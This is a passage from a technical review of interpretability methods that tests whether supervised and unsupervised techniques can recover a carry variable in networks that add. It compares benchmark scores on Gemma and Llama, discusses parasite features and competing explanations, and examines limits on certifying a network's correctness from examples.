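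They tested Google's Gemma 2 2B, which got 65% of the additions right, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which got 96%. They dropped any pair with a question the model got wrong. Half the pairs are random. In the other half, the source keeps the same tens digits but flips the carry, as with 17 + 75 = 92 and 11 + 71 = 82.

DAS could use 16 directions. Three other methods use masks over different kinds of features: the individual entries of the activation (its neurons), its principal components, and the features of publicly available SAEs. A mask assigns each feature a number from 0 to 1, and training on labelled pairs pushes these numbers towards selecting the features whose swap gives the predicted answer. The simplest method swaps the full activation vector and needs no training. The researchers ran every method at every layer, on both the last token of the question and the last token of the second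 number.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B, conference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) | 56 (69) |
| Mask over neurons | 33 (43) | 47 (58) | 42 (56) |
| Mask over principal components | 32 (44) | 37 (56) | 39 (56) |
| Mask over SAE features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) | 42 (56) |
| Full activation vector | 29 (35) | 35 (45) | 27 (34) |

All scores are interchange accuracies in percent. The first number is the average over all layers, and the number in brackets is the score at the best layer. Both use the better of the two tokens at each layer.

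The Gemma scores differ between versions of the paper by Mueller and colleagues. DAS scored 56 (69) on Gemma in the conference version, which would be the best result in the table, but 31 (35) in the current version. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) also give the lower figures in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a report on an open competition built on the benchmark. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, could reproduce only the current version's scores from the released code, so the lower figures are safer to use.

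These scores should be compared with what a method could get without finding the carry. A swap that changes nothing scores about 25. It fails on every carry-flipping pair but passes on a random pair when the two questions have the same carry, which happens about half the time (0.45² + 0.55² ≈ 0.5). Muratore and Mathis measured 26 for randomly chosen directions, close to this estimate. A swap that brings over the source's whole answer can score up to about 50. It fails on nearly all random pairs but passes on pairs like 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, where the source's answer, 82, is also the predicted one.

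Gemma's scores all lie between 25 and 50, so they are no evidence of a carry. Llama's best score, 65, is above that range but still weak. The score averages the success rates on carry-flipping pairs and random pairs, so a method could reach 65 by succeeding on every carry-flipping pair and only 30% of the random ones, fewer than it would get right by doing nothing. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS failed on the random pairs, and suspect that it had located the tens digit of the answer instead of the carry.

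### Did the search fail, or is there no carry?

Mueller and colleagues allow that the models may have no single carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form that these methods cannot isolate.

DAS works on the same models for other tasks, so the low carry scores are not a general weakness of the method. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, DAS can find the directions that hold the position of the right option, with best-layer scores of 93 for Gemma and 91 for Llama. There is also good reason to expect no carry in Llama, because Feucht and colleagues found that it adds on circles, and its circle with period 100 needs no carry from the units to the tens. A model that adds this way would fail the carry test even if all its answers were right.

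The researchers may have searched for Gemma's carry at the wrong token. Mueller and colleagues think the two models score differently because Llama reads each number as one token while Gemma reads one digit at a time. For 57 + 66 = 123, Gemma writes the 1 first and might work out the carry into the tens only at the next token, which the benchmark's baselines did not examine. Quirke and colleagues' small networks also resolve their carries late.

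Arad and colleagues describe two entries to the competition from one team, both of which extended DAS with non-linear functions during training. The simpler one raised the average score for finding the country of a city in Llama from 58 to 70, but on the carry it scored 53 (65), practically the same as ordinary DAS. The team submitted no carry score for the more flexible one. Even a high score would have needed further checks, because Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can construct a variable that the model doesn't use.

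Dalton ran into a similar problem with Olmo 3 7B, where probes could read the carry but DAS could rarely change it. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions didn't control the carry either. He acknowledges that the assumption of a carry may be wrong.

Dalton's experiments also suggest looking for the carry in Olmo's written reasoning, which the model can read back. When he blocked the model's attention to passages that used a carry, its later predictions changed more than when he blocked random passages. This effect was clear in the final version of the model. A search of one activation could miss a carry that the model has written down.

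### A network that must have a carry

The recurrent network that Chang and colleagues studied is a better test of the methods, because a network that adds one column at a time has to store the carry. Their network has a hidden state of 16 numbers, reads two 4-bit numbers from the units up, and adds all 256 possible pairs correctly. The task for the methods was to find the carries out of the first three columns.

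Their method, PLOT, looks for parts of the network that have the same effects as each carry:

1. In the written-out adder, it swaps one carry between many pairs of questions and records how the five output bits change.
2. In the network, it swaps each candidate site, such as a block of neurons or a few principal components at one step, and records how the output probabilities change.
3. It uses optimal transport, a way of matching two collections at the lowest total cost, to give each carry a set of weights over the sites with similar effects.
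4. On separate pairs, it chooses how many sites to swap and how strongly.

None of these steps trains any directions. PLOT can compare all the sites at once, or first choose the best step for each carry and then search within it. It can also pass the chosen step to DAS.

| Method | Interchange accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| PLOT, neurons, all steps at once | 0.767 | 24.6 |
| PLOT, neurons, best step first | 0.792 | 20.1 |
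| PLOT, principal components, all steps at once | 0.900 | 24.7 |
| PLOT, principal components, best step first | 0.936 | 20.4 |
| DAS, only at the steps PLOT chose | 0.991 | 15.2 |
| DAS, at every step | 0.991 | 54.7 |

Chang and colleagues give equal weight to pairs in which the carry changes and pairs in which it doesn't, because a method that does nothing would pass on every pair where the carry stays the same. Such a method therefore scores 0.5. Their reported scores are averages over five runs.

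The DAS result shows that the method can find a carry when there is one, which makes the low scores on language models more informative. However, the recurrent network was much easier to search because it had only four hidden states. PLOT correctly matched each carry to the state that follows its column.

In one run, PLOT needed only one or two principal components for each carry, compared with 8 to 16 neurons. PCA, which uses no labels, had already come close to isolating the carry in this network, and the labels served mainly to pick out the right component. On a similar network, MIPS recovered the carry without any carry labels.

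### Learning the carry from the model's own answers

DAS requires the right answer after every swap. Muratore and Mathis instead have the researcher write down in advance the list of answers that the variable can produce and a rule for how a swap should affect them.

Suppose the base question is 27 + 45 and the source question is 31 + 12. The listed answers are 72 (with a carry) and 62 (without one) for the base, and 53 and 43 for the source. On the source question, the unchanged model puts nearly all of its probability on 43, the answer without a carry. For the carry, the base should take on the source's preference, so after the swap the model should put nearly all of its probability on 62. Training then adjusts the directions so that the swap produces this change. The questions can be paired at random because the target comes from the model's own probabilities.

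This method scored 38 (46) on Gemma and 52 (64) on Llama, compared with 31 (35) and 54 (65) for DAS. Its advantage on Gemma may come from training for more steps than the published DAS runs did. When Muratore and Mathis gave both methods the same budget on a multiple-choice task, the two methods performed about equally well.

The benchmark lets the model write any number and counts only the predicted answer as correct. By this rule, the new method's carry directions scored 46.3 at one layer. They scored 71.3 when the researchers checked only which of the two listed answers the model preferred, so the swap often moved the model towards the right answer even when the model wrote some other number. The higher score is weak evidence of a carry, because directions that hold the answer's tens digit could score about 75 by passing on the carry-flipping pairs and about half of the random ones.

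Muratore and Mathis then tried to set the carry directly, without a source question. They trained a small function to shift Gemma's activation so that the model would answer as if the carry had a chosen value. This worked in 64% or 75% of cases, depending on the training objective, compared with 50% by chance. The same approach set the position of the right option in multiple-choice questions in 94.8% of cases. Gemma seems to have a variable for the position that researchers can control, but no comparable variable for the carry.

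On the multiple-choice task, directions trained on random pairs and the model's own answers scored 90.8, compared with 91.4 for directions trained on hand-built pairs and correct answers. So the labels on individual questions matter little once a researcher has defined the variable. But a researcher must know what a carry does to define it, and Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that writing the two possible sums requires solving the problem. Their method needs fewer labels than DAS, but it can't find a carry that a researcher hasn't already defined.

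### Why the benchmark does not test discovery

Mueller and colleagues call PCA and SAEs unsupervised because neither uses the carry algorithm to construct its features. However, the mask that selects among those features is trained on about 30,000 pairs, each with the answer that the algorithm predicts. The benchmark therefore tests whether any selection of SAE features can act as the carry when those answers guide the choice. An unsupervised search has to find the carry without that guidance.

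A supervised search can find a carry that an unsupervised one might miss. Suppose a dictionary has a separate feature for each pair of digits, as the sparsity penalty encourages. A supervised search could use a mask to select the 45 features whose pairs produce a carry and swap them together. A researcher looking at the dictionary without labels would see 45 entries from an addition table and might never think of grouping them.

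The comparison is also unfair to SAEs in some ways. DAS optimizes its directions for this test, while the SAEs learned their features beforehand without using it. SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly, and the benchmark keeps the base question's reconstruction error when it swaps features. If part of the carry were in that error, swapping features could not change that part.

The carry column also doesn't show which method is better. On Gemma, SAE features selected with labels beat DAS at the best layer, 44 to 35, but swapping the whole answer could score higher than either. The tasks with a clear variable give a more useful ranking. For the position of the right option in Gemma, DAS scored 77 (93), masks over neurons 63 (84) and masks over SAE features 51 (65). Across tasks, Mueller and colleagues found that SAE results ranged from near the best methods to near the worst, and rarely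 improved on plain neurons.

In a fair test of discovery, researchers would first choose features by a measure that doesn't involve carries, such as their effect on the answer, then write down what they think each one represents, and only then run the swaps.

### Labels, compute and scope

A supervised search takes more compute as a researcher checks more quantities and places. DAS trains a new set of directions for each combination of quantity, layer and token. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so checking one carry at two tokens takes 52 training runs. Chang and colleagues needed about 510 minutes to run DAS at every layer of this model for two multiple-choice variables. Choosing the layers with PLOT first cut this to 25 minutes, and accuracy fell only from 0.896 to 0.875. Masks over existing features took about 15 minutes, not counting SAE training.

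Unsupervised methods require a lot of computation at the start, and the amount depends mainly on the size of the network. After that, a researcher can look for any number of quantities in the same dictionary or decomposition.

| Approach | What it needs to know about the carry | Main cost | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | The predicted answer after each swap | A training run for each quantity, layer and token | One named quantity | Non-linear codes and quantities the researcher did not name |
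| Learning from the model's own answers | The two possible answers to each question | As for DAS | One named quantity | The same as DAS |
| PLOT | A written-out algorithm | A swap at each candidate site | All the named quantities together | A carry that does not line up with any candidate site |
| Masks over SAE features | The predicted answer after each swap | Training the SAE, then a mask for each quantity, layer and token | One named quantity | Anything the SAE failed to rebuild |
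| SAE without a mask | Nothing until someone names the features | Training a dictionary for each layer | All the features at that layer | A carry split among many features |
| Clustering hidden states | Nothing until someone names the clusters | Low for a small recurrent network | The whole recurrent network | A carry in states that do not form tight groups |
| Parameter decomposition | Nothing until someone names the pieces | Very high, even for small language models | All the weights the method splits | Duplicate carry routes |

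Supervised methods give the most accurate answer when the network contains the quantity the researcher named. Otherwise they return a low score, which doesn't show what the network does instead. A supervised search for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B would never reveal a circle with period 100, however many labelled pairs it used. An unsupervised method might return features for arcs of that circle, but it would not show whether the model uses them as a group.

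Researchers can combine the two approaches by using an unsupervised method to suggest a quantity and an interchange intervention to test it. Shabalin and Piotrowski did the reverse by using DAS to pick out transcoder features. When nobody knows a network's algorithm, researchers need a suggested quantity before they can run the test.

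## What would a recovered algorithm show about how the network computes?

Suppose an unsupervised method found a part of a network that matches the carry. A researcher could then make one of three claims, each needing more evidence than the one before. The weakest is that the activations contain enough information to work out the carry. A stronger claim is that the network uses the carry to produce its answer. The strongest is that the network's parts compute the answer by the steps of the carry algorithm.

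### The evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain the carry | A simple probe predicts the carry on new questions, and does so much better than a probe of an untrained network | The network may ignore the carry |
| The network uses the carry | Changing the carry changes the answer as predicted, and removing it causes errors | The change may act through a route that the network does not normally use |
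| The network follows the carry algorithm | Changing any of the algorithm's quantities, alone or together, has the predicted effect on every kind of question | Another algorithm may pass the same tests |

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the strongest claim a precise form called causal abstraction. It requires a translation from the network's activations to the algorithm's quantities, and two routes must lead to the same result for every allowed change:

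translate(run(network, change)) = run(algorithm, translated change)

We can change the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the change first and then run the algorithm. Interchange accuracy estimates how often the two procedures give the same result when the change is a swap between two questions.

An average may not show where the agreement fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore sorts the inputs into groups where swaps work between members, and trains a classifier to predict the group of a new input. For an adder, this could show that a proposed carry variable works on ordinary questions but fails on carries that cascade across digits.

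Interpreting even a successful swap requires assumptions. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists three for this kind of test: the swapped parts include every route to the answer, the swap does not activate a dormant route, and the score measures the property of interest.

Geiger and his co-authors also discuss a requirement from the philosophy of representation, by which an activation represents the carry only if it can also misrepresent the carry. If an adder that carries column by column answers 903 to 555 + 448, its activations may have recorded no carry into the hundreds. In that case, setting that carry to 1 should correct the answer to 1003.

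### A quantity that the network contains but does not pass on

Darade and Thorat tested the difference between containing a quantity and using it. Their transformers receive a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and have to give that digit of N written in base B. In base 16, for example, 255 is 15 sixteens and 15 units, so the answer is 15 for positions 0 and 1, and 0 for position 2. The formula is

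answer = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It suggests a sequence of steps: compute Bᴰ, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder after division by B. Three networks with ten layers got 99.83% of answers right on combinations of numbers and bases that were not in training.

Probes gave some support for these steps, but they could also read much of the same information from the networks before training. At the token for D, probes on the trained network predicted Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00, meaning they explained all the variation, and the quotient N / Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96. A linear formula using only N, B and D reached 0.25 and 0.50 respectively, so the network had made both quantities much easier to read. For the quotient, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network and a perfect score.

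Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions read from the D token with what they read on a different question. If that token supplied the quotient, a replacement from a question with a different N should have changed the answer. Replacements from questions with a different N or a different B never did. When only D differed, the network gave the other question's answer in 99.84% of cases. The answer positions therefore take only the requested digit position from this token, although its activations also contain the quotient.

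A search for the important attention connections gave a similar result. N, B and D travel to the answer positions by mostly separate routes. With only these routes, which make up about 20% of the candidate connections, the network still got 93.4% of answers right.

This result rules out the quotient at the D token as the step that leads to the answer, but the networks may still divide N by Bᴰ at the answer positions, which Darade and Thorat did not analyze. An unsupervised method that returned a feature for the quotient at the D token would describe the activations correctly, but the feature would mislead anyone who took it for a step in the algorithm. A carry feature needs a causal test just as much.

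### Carry features that work through spurious pathways

Causal tests can mislead too. Ordinary DAS, which only rotates the activations, did not find a convincing carry in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave the search slightly more freedom, and it then controlled the tens digit very reliably, but they argue that it still had not found the network's carry.

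In the ordinary version, the direction that the swap reads from the source question is also the direction along which it changes the base question. The more flexible version can read along one direction r and write along another direction w:

h_new = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if adding the units produces a carry and 0 if it doesn't, and the later layers don't use it. The second is the number of tens in the answer, which the later layers output. For 27 + 45 = 72 the activation is (1, 7), and for 31 + 12 = 43 it is (0, 4).

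With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the swap measures a difference of −1 in the first number and subtracts 1 from both numbers. This gives (0, 6), and the network outputs 62, as the carry algorithm predicts. The swap also matches the algorithm's predictions on every other pair of questions. But the later layers never use the first number, and the swap itself created the link between the two numbers.

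Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates the inputs into two groups and another that pushes the output in a chosen way. The two directions can be unrelated. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the groups are far enough apart, relative to the spread within each group, that swaps between groups push the output across its boundary and swaps within a group don't. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations, so ordinary DAS can also find parasite features.

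To show that this happens in practice, they searched Pythia 1B, a small language model, for a rule that no competent language model should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The search found a feature that appeared to implement it.

They used three checks on the carry feature in Llama:

- **Mapping the space.** They moved activations to points throughout the two-dimensional space that the search had found and recorded how the answer changed. Questions with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but moving along that diagonal left the answer alone. The answer rose or fell by 10 only along the other diagonal. For a real feature, the agreement between subject and verb, each group of prompts already lay in the region that produced its own output.
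- **Removing it.** Without these two dimensions, accuracy on two-digit sums went from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as after removing two random dimensions.
- **Asking for something absurd.** They trained the search to make the carry change the answer by some other number from 1 to 9. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for each number.

The last check is the most convincing, because no sensible algorithm has a carry worth 3. The removal test is weaker, since other parts of a network can compensate for a removed part, as the attention heads did in Quirke and colleagues' adders. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that Llama might still store a carry in a non-linear form.

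Quirke and colleagues' swaps are less exposed to this problem because they exchanged existing activations without training any directions. *Parasite Features* suggests that sparse autoencoders could merge two unrelated directions into one feature. Parameter decomposition should be better protected, although nobody has tested this. A subcomponent also reads one direction and writes another, but the subcomponents must add up to the network's weights. If one subcomponent added a link that the network lacks, another would have to cancel it, and masks that removed only one of the two would change the output.

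### Several algorithms can fit the same network

Suppose a feature passes all these checks. The network might still fit more than one algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to list the possible explanations. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. XOR is also the answer bit of a binary column with no incoming carry, and there are several ways to compute it:

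- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The first formula computes a AND b, the carry out of the column, as an intermediate step, but the second doesn't. Both give the same answer bit, so only looking inside the network could show whether it computes a carry.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR without the rest, and found 85. Each part had on average about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, which gives 45,543 explanations in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swaps behaved as each algorithm predicts. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

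Larger networks made this worse. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations from the first search rose from 38 to 910,000. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These are toy networks, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so it gives an explanation few chances to fail. An adder for six-digit numbers has a trillion possible inputs and many quantities to test together. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained one network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, which suggests that richer tasks narrow the choice of explanation. They add that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show that it does.

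*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the *Parasite Features* researchers, proved that if the translation between network and algorithm can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it, so fit alone can't decide between them. The proof assumes that each input produces a distinct activation at every layer, that some activation at each layer can produce any given output, and that the algorithm's steps can fit into the order of the layers. A flexible enough translation can then act as a lookup table, recognising which two questions are involved in a swap and supplying an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts.

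The researchers also trained such flexible translations for the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with the other person's name. The translations reached 100% interchange accuracy even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

The most obvious reply is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which translations we allow, and argue that this choice should depend on the explanation's purpose. In their example, a rotation was enough to find a sensible algorithm in a network that compares pairs of objects. But the parasite features show that even slightly more flexible translations are risky, and a rotation may miss a carry that the network stores along a curve.

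Another reply is to test the translation on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in training and testing, their flexible translation failed. Such tests are a useful safeguard, although other flexible translations in the same paper did work on unseen test data.

Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that two explanations can both be acceptable if each predicts what the network does and helps people control it. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. An explanation that is acceptable in this sense may be enough for someone who wants to predict an adder's mistakes, but we still would not know whether the adder carries digits.

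An unsupervised method has no proposed algorithm to fit, so it cannot distort its translation of the network's activations to produce a carry. But the same risk returns when a person searches thousands of features for the one that best matches the carry.

### Do simplicity and sparsity narrow the choice?

Choosing an explanation requires some preference for simplicity. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out, every circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself, but that interpretation is useless. Unsupervised methods build a preference for simplicity into their objectives by favoring short formulas, few features or few subcomponents.

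Choosing the shortest program sometimes only expresses a preference. The 24 labellings that MIPS compared for its binary adder all describe the same clusters and the same moves between them, so no experiment on the network could support the one with the shortest program over the others. However, the pairing of the clusters, which corresponds to the carry, is a fact about the network and holds under any labelling.

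In other cases, a preference for the simpler algorithm can be tested. Suppose a network adds correctly except for a mistake on one rare carry cascade. An algorithm that includes the mistake would match the network better than the ordinary carry algorithm. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still be more useful for prediction. A researcher can check this by comparing how well the two algorithms predict the network's answers to new questions.

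A sparse explanation can also be wrong about a network, for example by leaving out a duplicate carry route. Méloux and colleagues conclude that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments, and ask why we should reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node. Parameter decomposition adds stricter constraints, but two runs on the same language model still split it into noticeably different pieces. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that theory could help by showing when SAEs, probes and DAS must find equivalent features.

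### Why correct answers cannot prove that a network adds

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, show why testing a model's answers cannot replace an account of its mechanism, even when the algorithm is hard to pin down. They ask how many solved examples it takes to be certain that a model is right on every input. A set of examples is a certificate if every model in a given class that gets them all right is right on every input.

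The proof constructs models that are almost right:

1. Choose t of the input bits. They can take 2ᵗ different patterns, which divide the inputs into 2ᵗ separate blocks.
2. For each block, build a model that is right everywhere else and wrong somewhere inside that block.
3. No two of these models make a mistake on the same input, so each example can expose at most one of them.
4. A certificate therefore needs at least 2ᵗ examples.

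Since t can be as large as the number of input bits, the requirement grows exponentially. Very little extra capacity is enough to build these almost-right models. One more gate is enough for threshold-gate circuits with at least two layers, and one more attention head in the last layer plus six more numbers in the residual stream are enough for an idealised transformer. Some functions that need few examples in the smaller class need exponentially many in the larger one.

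Accepting a small fixed error rate makes certification much easier, but a fixed fraction of exponentially many inputs can still be an enormous number of mistakes. If we allow only a modest number of mistakes in total, certification remains exponentially hard.

These models are artificial, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also studied trained ones. Each network received two binary numbers and a proposed sum, and had to classify the sum as right or wrong. They trained 150 transformers for each of three lengths, with the correct carries and intermediate sums as extra targets. They tested only networks that had made no mistakes on large training and validation checks.

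| Length of each number | Networks with mistakes on the test set | Median number of mistakes among them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1 of 150 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 10 of 150 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 44 of 150 | 15.5 |

The mistakes were rare, and at 10 bits no two of the ten faulty networks shared one. Someone who knew where the mistakes were could use ten examples to show that all ten networks were faulty. A tester using random examples would need 3,010,601 for a 95% chance of doing the same, nearly all of the roughly 3.15 million in the test set.

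Concentrating on wrong sums that differ from the right one in one of the three highest bits helped find mistakes, but it missed some, including all of those made by one faulty 12-bit network. So even networks trained with carry labels can make rare errors that sampling is unlikely to find. The theorem applies only to evidence from questions and answers. It doesn't rule out proving a network correct by studying its weights, which is a good reason to want a recovered algorithm.

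### What a recovered algorithm would let researchers do

A recovered algorithm should predict the network's mistakes on questions that weren't used to find it. Quirke and Barez's account of their one-layer network explains its errors on long cascades. A researcher with a decomposed adder could list the cascades that its carry pieces don't cover, predict errors on them, and then run the network on those cascades and on similar ones that the pieces do cover. An explanation that only fit the original questions could predict both sets of results only by chance.

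A recovered algorithm should also allow precise edits, such as switching off the carry into one column. These edits are better evidence of how the network computes when they change weights it already uses. Parasite features also give precise control over the answer, but by adding a link that was not there.

The most valuable result would be a program that researchers could check exhaustively and connect to the network. The proof for MIPS's binary adder covers only the extracted program, but a proof about the network itself may be feasible. With four clusters and four possible pairs of input bits, there are only 16 moves to check. A researcher would draw a region around each cluster and prove that every point in it moves to the right region and gives the right output bit. Repeating the argument for each column would prove the network correct for numbers of any length.

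The gain could be larger for a transformer. There are 10¹² addition questions with two six-digit numbers, but only 600 combinations of column and digit pair. If separate parts of the network computed each column's digit sum and carry, researchers could check these 600 cases and then the rule that combines the carries. They would also need to show that interference between columns is never large enough to change a digit. This is the strongest of the three claims, and finding a piece that matches the carry is not nearly enough to support it.

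### What it would not tell us

Finding carries in a small adder would not show that larger models also use them. Quirke and colleagues found the same basic structure in 27 models, but all were small transformers that read one digit at a time, while Llama 3.1 8B seems to add largely by representing numbers as points on circles. Researchers would have to repeat the causal tests in each kind of model.

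Success with carries would also be weak evidence that a method can find mechanisms nobody has described. Researchers know what a carry is, so they can include cascades in the data, recognise a carry among thousands of pieces, and tell when the settings are wrong. They could do none of this for an unfamiliar algorithm, which is easy to miss. For example, researchers at first used the wrong transform to analyse networks trained on modular multiplication. Even if an unsupervised method had returned the right pieces, a person looking for the wrong pattern could have dismissed them as noise.

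A better test would hide the networks' algorithms from the people running the method. One group could build or train networks with unusual algorithms, and another could decompose the networks and write down the algorithms it found. The first group could then check those descriptions against new inputs and interventions.
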